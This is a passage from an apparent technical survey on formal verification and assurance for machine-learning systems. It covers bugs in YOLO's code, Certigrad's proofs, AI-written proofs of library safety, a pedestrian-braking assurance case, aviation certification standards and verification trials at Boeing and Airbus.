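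A proof that covers only the network or only the software running it does not rule out attacks on the other. For example, a verifier can prove that the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never outputs more than 1 for inputs from 0 to 2, but the proof assumes the weights do not change. If an overflow changes the weight on the second ReLU from −1 to 0, the program computes ReLU(x) instead, which is 2 at x = 2. Conversely, a network that misreads stop signs will still misread them when the program running it has no bugs.

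### Static analysis, type checking and deductive proof

Three methods address flaws in code. A loop that adds up n weights, numbered w[0] to w[n − 1], shows how they differ:

1. Set total = 0 and i = 0.
2. While i < n, add w[i] to the total and increase i by 1.

A common mistake is to write i ≤ n in the second step. The program then also reads w[n], which is whatever follows the last weight in memory.

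Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser can compute the range of i, much as interval arithmetic does for a network, and warn that i may reach n. Sound analysers report every possible error of the kinds they cover, but also raise false alarms. Other analysers look for likely bugs and may miss some.

Type checking is a simpler form of static analysis. It confirms that each operation receives the right kind of data, for example that w contains numbers and not text. An ordinary type checker would not flag i ≤ n, because n is a valid number.

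Deductive proof shows that a program meets a specification. For a loop, the programmer usually supplies an invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. Here it is that i lies between 0 and n, and that the total equals the sum of the first i weights. A solver then checks three things:

- At the start, i is 0 and the total is 0, which is the sum of no weights.
- If the invariant is true before a pass, then i < n, so w[i] exists, and adding it keeps the invariant true.
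- The loop stops when i = n, so the total is the sum of all the weights.

With i ≤ n, the second check fails because w[n] does not exist. Writing such annotations takes training that most programmers lack, according to a post from Dafny (2025), a programming language designed to make these proofs easier. In CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to the same post.

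### Bugs in a vision program

For TIGARS, Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a standard industrial static analysis tool, on the C and C++ code of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an open-source program that finds objects in images. Two of the project's partners had used YOLO in an early prototype of a self-driving golf buggy. The analysis included the code that loads weights, processes images, multiplies matrices and trains the network, as well as third-party code for graphics processors and webcams. The table summarises the results, which Bloomfield and colleagues report.

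| Possible fault | How it arises | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked calls to free() | The program releases memory without checking that this is valid | The network runs with wrong but plausible weights |
| Memory leaks | The program fails to release memory or close files | Crashes, unpredictable behaviour or corrupted data |
| Division by zero | A divisor in the training code, including the cost calculation, may be zero | A crash, if the vehicle trains the network while in use |
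| Unsafe handling of files and buffers | Outside data reaches files or memory that it should not | An attacker hijacks system files or overwrites memory |
| Conflict over a shared image buffer | One part of the program changes a webcam image while another part uses it | The network misses objects, mislabels them or detects objects that are not there |

The tool also found violations of MISRA, a set of rules for writing C in critical systems. One kind of violation could make YOLO crash or fail to start if its configuration file was corrupted.

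A crash is easy to detect, and Khlaaf and Ryan recommended that a vehicle check whether YOLO is still running and respond safely if it stops. Wrong weights are harder to notice because the program keeps producing answers. An engineer can usually work out what a faulty array in ordinary code is for, but one wrong weight in a network may change nothing or many decisions, depending on how sensitive the network is to it.

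These were all potential faults. Khlaaf and Ryan had not yet traced which functions the faults affected, and did not show that any had changed what YOLO detected. The buffer conflict was in demonstration code that a vehicle might not use. A clean report would not have proved the code safe either, since a bug finder can miss errors. The study did show that established tools work on the software around a network, and that engineers could fix much of what the tools found without changing the program's behaviour.

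Similar faults can affect language models. *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, by the formal-methods company Theorem, discusses a bug in the step that narrows a language model's choice to the K most likely next tokens. Theorem uses it to illustrate rare faults that a limited testing budget can miss until customers run into them.

### The Python gap

Polyspace could analyse YOLO because YOLO is written in C and C++. Most machine-learning frameworks rely on Python, and Khlaaf and Ryan called the lack of methods for analysing Python a "large gap" that needed immediate attention.

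Python is dynamically typed, so a name can refer to a number and later to text. If a program reads a speed from a file as the text "30" and doubles it, Python returns the text "3030" without an error. A program's behaviour is hard to analyse when the kind of data each name will hold is unknown. Programmers can add type hints, which outside tools check, but Python does not enforce them. Critical industries had also avoided such languages, so few researchers had a reason to build tools for them, and nobody had fully defined Python's behaviour mathematically.

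Overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. Python prevents this for its own whole numbers, but it can still happen in libraries such as NumPy, which store numbers in fixed-size formats and do most of their arithmetic in compiled code. Khlaaf and Ryan's view that Python prevents overflow is therefore only partly right.

By 2026, AI had made Python code easier to test. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran an AI agent on more than 100 popular Python packages and found bugs, including one in a NumPy function that draws random numbers. The agent's fix was wrong, and Anthropic's researchers traced the bug to a numerically unstable calculation. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust, a language with strict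 type checking, and applied Verus, a formal proof tool for Rust programs. A correct interpreter runs Python programs as written, including their bugs, so it would still turn the string "30" into "3030" when a program doubles it.

TIGARS also suggested rewriting safety-critical software in a language that tools can verify. Runtime Verification, another formal-methods company, describes rewriting a piece of C code in Rust, testing that the two versions behave alike, and translating the Rust into Lean to prove that it lacks a particular kind of bug.

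### A training system with a proof

A bug in training code can be harder to find than one in the code that runs the network. If a network learns badly, the cause may be noisy data, a poor design or a programming error, and the symptoms look alike. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) addressed this by using Lean to write a training system, Certigrad, and prove it correct.

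Training depends on gradients, which measure how the error changes when each weight changes. Selsam and colleagues illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this, Lean reduces the claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false for most x, so the proof fails. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake because both sides equal 0.5 there. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives 0.12 and the right one gives 0.88.

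Certigrad trains networks that include random steps, so each gradient it computes is a random estimate. The main theorem is that these estimates are right on average:

E[computed gradient] = gradient of E[cost]

E stands for the average over the random steps. The attempt to prove this exposed two errors in a short piece of code that stores results for reuse. It also revealed conditions missing from the specification, such as the requirement that every part of the network have a unique identifier.

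Selsam and colleagues assumed standard mathematical facts instead of proving them, which is risky. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0 makes it possible to prove that 0 = 1, and then anything else. Their first draft left out some conditions of this kind, which they added later.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but the running program rounds them. It also does not cover Eigen, the library that multiplies the matrices. On a small image-generating network, Certigrad learned as well as TensorFlow, a widely used framework, and took 7% longer per pass through the data. A network trained with correct gradients can still be unsafe, because it may have learned from misleading examples.

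### Proofs written by AI

AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported an estimated 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587. Attackers can run similar scans, and a defender who fixes every reported bug still doesn't know how many remain.

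Proof could settle that question, but it has required a great deal of work. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe it as about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

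Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program checks the result. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Earlier, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the whole proof.

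In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, short programs that pass varied data to a library and watch for crashes. Each test already implies a requirement, that the library should handle any data without crashing, but running the test checks only the data it tries. The researchers turned 239 tests into statements of this form:

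for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). The work took a few weeks. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. OpenNET reports that Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

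The proofs have limits, and several of them matter for a vehicle.

| What the proof covers | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|
| The functions that the 239 tests call | A buffer overflow in a function that no test calls |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | A conflict like the one over YOLO's image buffer |
| One run on one input | A leak that fills the memory after days of driving |
| A model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Division of a whole number by zero, which returns a value on RISC-V but stops a program on an ordinary PC processor |
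| A normal exit | A decompression program that always returns an empty file |

Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version and not to copies already in use.

The new proofs took a few weeks for 123 libraries, far less than the 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel, but most of them cover only how the code ends, while seL4's proof covers what the code does. One result is closer to seL4's. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard.

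Other projects soon went beyond some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, the usual processor type for PCs, which is harder to model than RISC-V. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to machine code for the Arm processors that most phones use. They cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

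### Is specification now the main cost?

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. Their company sells this kind of expertise, but they give evidence. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the database Etcd, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

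Proofs about compiled code avoid much of this problem because the checker works on the program's actual instructions, not a separate description of them. The processor still has to be described, but one description serves for every program that runs on it. Leip points out that verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler.

The effort needed to write a specification depends on the property. "Never crashes" means the same for every library, and the fuzz tests already existed, so specification took little effort. Theorem's *lf-lean* extends this idea to tasks such as translating code. Engineers write one generator that produces the specification for every translation, so their effort stays constant as the number of programs grows.

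Properties specific to one program take more work to prove. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody has to read them because Lean checks them. People do have to trust the specifications and processor description that the proofs rest on, which total about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's code. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Leaving the review to AI as well would be risky, because AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

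Some vulnerabilities break rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a car's software might install new network weights without checking who sent them. The software would not crash, so a proof that it never crashes would not reveal the flaw. To prove that the flaw is absent, someone first has to think of the rule that the software must install only signed updates.

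Writing the specification is therefore becoming the largest part of the work for rules like this one, but not for memory safety, which would cover several of the faults in YOLO. Even the rules that take more work to specify are usually easier to write for software than for a vision network. "Install only signed weights" refers to files and keys, which have exact definitions, unlike the pedestrians in a camera image. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification of security properties as the ninth most important priority for AI security. The paper's example, preventing an AI system from sending data out without authorisation, is also a rule about software that engineers could state without specifying everything the model might do.

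## From a proof to a justified claim

A proof about a network supports a claim about a vehicle only through further reasoning. That reasoning is set out in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a claimed property, such as acceptable safety in a stated environment. TIGARS used a form with three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, proof or other record. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it.

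Bloomfield and colleagues list what a case for an autonomous system should cover at a minimum:

- what the system is and where it will operate
- how much trust it needs
- whether it is trustworthy enough to deploy
- whether it will stay trustworthy as its surroundings and the threats to it change

They also advise engineers to choose verification methods by the role each would play in the case.

### A case for stopping at pedestrians

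Take the claim that a vehicle stops for pedestrians in its operating area. Suppose the area consists of dry streets in daylight, where the vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s. It needs up to half a second to start braking and then slows by at least 5 m/s². From top speed it therefore stops within

10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 15 m

No controller can do better, so the claim has to leave out anyone who steps into the road closer than that. A short case might look like this:

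- Claim: the vehicle stops before it reaches any pedestrian who is standing in its path at least 15 m ahead.
- Argument: the vehicle stops in time if it sees the pedestrian, decides to brake and brakes hard enough, so the claim follows from four smaller ones.
  - Perception: the software reports every such pedestrian and never overstates the distance by more than 2 m. Evidence: tests on recorded and staged scenes from the operating area.
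  - Planning: the network that chooses the vehicle's action brakes whenever the reported distance is 17 m or less. Evidence: a theorem.
  - Braking: the vehicle slows by at least 5 m/s² within half a second of the command. Evidence: track tests with worn tyres and a full load.
  - Operating area: the vehicle does not drive in rain, in the dark or above 10 m/s. Evidence: tests of the speed limiter and the weather checks.

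The theorem supports only the claim about planning. If v is the vehicle's speed and d the reported distance, it states that

if 0 ≤ v ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 17, then the output is "brake"

The 17 m allow 15 m for stopping and 2 m for perception error. This is a functional specification with two meaningful inputs, which current verifiers handle well on small networks. But the claim about perception is based on tests. If those tests show that the software misses one pedestrian in 10,000, "any" in the main claim has to be replaced with a rate, and a stronger proof about planning would not improve that rate.

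### Five premises

Even within the planning branch, the theorem helps only if five premises hold:

1. The property captures the requirement.
2. The verified model is the deployed system.
3. The verifier is correct.
4. The assumptions about the environment hold.
5. The result survives updates.

The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the chances that each is false. Suppose engineers put their doubts about the premises at 10%, 2%, 1%, 10% and 5%, in the order listed. They can then be at least 72% confident that the theorem supports the claim made in the case. Halving the doubt about the environment would raise that figure by five percentage points, compared with half a point for the verifier.

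A property can be true of the network without capturing the requirement. Suppose the "brake" output slows the vehicle by only 2 m/s², and a separate "emergency stop" output gives the full 5 m/s². The theorem still holds, but the vehicle now needs 30 m to stop. Engineers can prevent this by deriving the property from a model of the whole vehicle, as the proofs in differential dynamic logic do, because the derivation fails when the distances don't fit. This works well for mistakes about motion, but it does not reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as not braking so suddenly that the car behind runs into the vehicle. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the same difficulty in aviation, where engineers normally start from written "shall" statements but a trained network gets its behaviour from data.

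The deployed network may also differ from the verified one. Developers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them for a small onboard processor, often by storing the weights with fewer digits. A weight stored in steps of 0.01 can be off by up to 0.005. If that weight multiplies the distance, the error at 17 m can be up to 0.085, which could change the decision of a network that scored "brake" only 0.05 above the next option. The remedy is to verify the converted network, which works well if the manufacturer fixes the processor and the order of its arithmetic, and less well if either can vary. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour.

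A faulty verifier can report that it has proved a property when it has not. Proof certificates are the best available remedy. The verified checker has so far handled only small networks, but a planner with two inputs could well be small enough. Certificates might also reduce the paperwork, because EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may need no formal approval if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If certifiers applied the same principle to network verifiers, a team would have to qualify only the checker.

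Assumptions about the environment can fail in more ways than anyone can list. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 m ahead. The vehicle covers 5 m before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 8.4 m/s, yet every statement in the case remains true. If engineers foresee this, they can limit the speed beside parked vehicles to 6.7 m/s, so that the vehicle can stop within 8 m. A runtime monitor can enforce that limit and check the weather and location. These measures work for hazards that engineers have foreseen and can measure, but they do much less for a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

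An update can invalidate a case even when it doesn't change the verified part. Suppose a new camera sometimes overstates distances by 3 m instead of 2 m. The planning network is unchanged and the theorem is still true, but the vehicle may now start to brake only 14 m from the pedestrian, and would then hit them at about 3 m/s. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires an impact analysis for any change to the onboard platform, and that an earlier approval does not carry over automatically. Rerunning a proof on a small network takes seconds or minutes, but the team may also have to repeat the tests that support the claim about perception, which takes much more effort.

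### The same premises for a claim about vulnerabilities

Another example is the claim that no outsider can take control of the vehicle's vision software. Suppose a team has proved that the software never crashes or corrupts memory, whatever file it receives.

| Premise | One way it fails | Remedy | How well the remedy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property captures the requirement | An attacker installs unsigned network weights | List the ways in and write a rule for each | Well for known kinds of attack, poorly for new ones |
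| The verified program is the deployed one | The vehicle contains an older copy of a library, without the repairs that the proof needed | Compare the installed program with the verified one, byte by byte | Very well |
| The proof checker is correct | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through | Check the proof again with an independent checker | Very well, because checkers can be small |
| The assumptions about the environment hold | Someone with access to the vehicle changes its memory directly | Use hardware that resists tampering | Partly, since it mainly raises the cost of an attack |
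| The result survives updates | A supplier releases a new version of a library | Rerun the proof for every release | Well, if the old specification still fits |

Unlike in the pedestrian case, the software team can settle two of the premises almost completely. The hard premise is again that the property captures the requirement, because "no vulnerabilities" covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers review the hazard analysis during operation, and whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears.

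### What certifiers accept

Certification is a legal judgement rather than a scientific one. Fisher and colleagues define it as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. They describe standards as documents, usually written by panels of experts, that explain how to show compliance. A valid proof therefore supports certification only if the certifier accepts it as evidence.

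ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is a voluntary international standard that deals entirely with formal methods for neural networks. It explains how to choose a property, apply a solver or another formal method, and manage the results from design to operation. It covers only robustness properties, acknowledges the limits of guarantees around single test inputs, and describes formal methods as complementary to other methods.

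In aviation, EASA has gone furthest towards accepting proof. It worked with the aerospace company Collins to study formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. EASA concluded that these methods can help meet several of its certification objectives by checking stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several techniques that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. Developers who want to use formal methods get little direction. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines specify the tools or methods for meeting them.

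The binding rules are not yet final. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises a draft that takes a "performance-based approach", with requirements on performance, data quality and process. The summary does not mention formal proof. The first issue of the standard would not cover information security, so it would not support a claim about vulnerabilities. EUROCAE set a target of the end of 2026 for a separate report on security concerns.

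EASA's initial policy and the draft standard also exclude the most critical uses, even for a network with a proof. Aviation grades components from A to E by how much harm a failure could do, and a failure at A or B could kill people. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at those two levels, and the draft standard covers nothing above level C.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and pilots can ignore the suggestions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its intended use, and its training data and process, along with test results.

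For road vehicles, three documents are built around assurance cases. UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and provides a template for the argument at each stage.

| Document | Status | Position on formal proof |
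|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in August 2023 | Explains how to use it, for robustness only |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published in March 2024; comments on the proposed Issue 3 closed in August 2026 | Permits it |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | In draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 | Absent from the committee's summary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Permits it |
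| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Permits it |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021 | Permits it, as an alternative or addition to testing |

None of the six makes formal proof compulsory for a learned component.

### Trials at Boeing and Airbus

*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, reports a trial on two networks supplied by Boeing. One network classifies photographs taken as an aircraft approaches an obstacle. It recognises people and ground vehicles and should report anything else as new. It has about 100,000 units and an overall error rate of 30%. The researchers tried to prove pointwise robustness for 20 images that it classified correctly, with a limit of two hours per image.

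| Largest change to any pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs cover almost nothing that could happen to a camera. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and every successful proof covers only changes smaller than that gap.

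The other Boeing network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It predicts the probability of a collision from the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of a vehicle on the ground, and the system abandons the landing if that probability exceeds 75%. Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 simulated landings that ended in a collision and 50 that did not, all of which the network had judged correctly. They checked whether its decision stayed the same when the inputs changed slightly, within radii of different sizes. Each check took less than a second. All 50 safe cases passed at every radius. Of the collision cases, 48 passed at the smallest radius and 45 at the largest.

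The failures may not be mistakes, because, as Kouvaros and colleagues suggest, a larger change can turn a collision into a near miss, and the network is then right to change its answer. When they altered one input at a time, the network was most sensitive to the speed of the other vehicle, and a slower vehicle may never reach the runway in time. The property required the decision to stay the same where the correct decision may have changed, so it did not capture the requirement. Kouvaros and colleagues name scale as the biggest remaining obstacle, followed by the lack of richer specifications for perception.

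At Airbus, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, studied networks that estimate the stress in parts of an aircraft from the loads on it. Such estimates could let an airline maintain each aircraft according to its own history, instead of assuming the worst for the whole fleet. The networks have 216 inputs and 81 outputs and replace a slow physical simulation. The property came from the company's structural experts. If every load changes by at most 5%, then

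- an estimate of size 10 or less may change by at most 1
- a larger estimate may change by at most 5%

Airbus had previously checked this by sampling inputs at random around each point. Ducoffe and colleagues tested 1,000 points. They first ran an attack to look for violations. Where it found none, they used a fast incomplete verifier to try to prove that none existed, then settled any points still undecided with a slow complete verifier.

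| Network | Refuted by the attack | Proved by the fast verifier | Proved by the complete verifier | Running time saved, compared with the complete verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 2 passes through the data | 442 | 554 | 4 | 94% |
| Trained for 500 passes | 448 | 529 | 23 | 71% |

The tools returned a conclusive result at every point for a property that engineers had chosen on physical grounds. About 44% of the points violated it, although Ducoffe and colleagues describe the property as very permissive. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was developing for use. The property also concerns stability, not accuracy, so a network with a constant output would satisfy it.

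### Should proof be compulsory?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want developers of high-risk systems to supply a quantitative guarantee (see their proposal for guaranteed safe AI in the section on images and language). Aviation offers a practical argument for this. Certifiers of ordinary flight software check how much of the code the tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this measure is worthless for a neural network, because every input exercises every unit to some degree and a single test can achieve 100%. If so, regulators need another way to judge whether a network has been adequately checked, and a proof over a stated region of inputs is an obvious candidate. Requiring a guarantee would also force developers to write down what their networks should do.

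The Boeing photographs show the danger of such a rule. A regulator who demanded "a formal proof of robustness" would have received 20 valid proofs at a radius of 0.0001. Companies would choose properties that are easy to prove. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify the property and the range of inputs, which nobody can yet do for a camera. A regulator who instead refused to approve any component without a meaningful proof would rule out learned vision altogether.

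TIGARS treats proof as one source of evidence, to be combined with testing, monitoring and diverse components. This fits the pedestrian example, where a theorem suits planning and track tests suit the brakes. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to judge how well the combined evidence supports the claim, and a gap can go unnoticed in a long safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that safety cases need more emphasis on reasoning and evidence to be robust. A reasonable compromise is to expect a proof wherever engineers can state the property in meaningful quantities and existing tools can prove or refute it, and to ask for an explanation when that proof is missing.

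Others argue that no body of evidence collected before release can be enough. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that regulators approve pairs of uses and contexts, and revise the list as they learn more. Testing would take place in three stages, and a system could move back as well as forward:

- Early-phase testing, in a laboratory or on a model, checks that the parts work together and builds a model of the system.
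- Transitional testing puts the system into difficult real situations under close control, to find out where it fails.
- Confirmatory testing deploys it in the approved contexts, with monitoring that decreases as confidence grows.

They compare this with how the United States approves medicines, first for limited uses and then for wider ones.

Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot. If it loses the connection with probability p in any minute, and a robot is underneath with probability q, the risk of landing on a robot during a ten-minute flight is about 10pq. If q is 0.01 and p is 0.001 in the suburbs, the risk is one in 10,000. In a city, where buildings block the signal, p might be 0.01 and the risk one in 1,000. A regulator with a limit of one in 5,000 would approve flights only in the suburbs.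 The designers could then restrict the drone to landing on flat roofs in the city, where there are no robots, and apply again. A formal model with p and q as parameters lets engineers calculate the risk before they build anything, and replace their guesses with measurements later.

The comparison with medicines has limits. An approved drug keeps the same formula, while a vehicle's software changes with every update. Monitoring also finds some dangers only after they have hurt someone. And formal models, as Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge, do not determine how much risk is acceptable.

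EASA's initial policy, the FAA's first approvals and the draft aviation standard all assume that the network's weights stay fixed in operation, so continuing certification does not mean that the network keeps learning. A proof about fixed weights remains true as long as nobody changes them. Evidence from operation concerns everything else in the case: how often perception misses someone, how well the brakes work after three winters, and whether the streets still resemble the ones in the tests.
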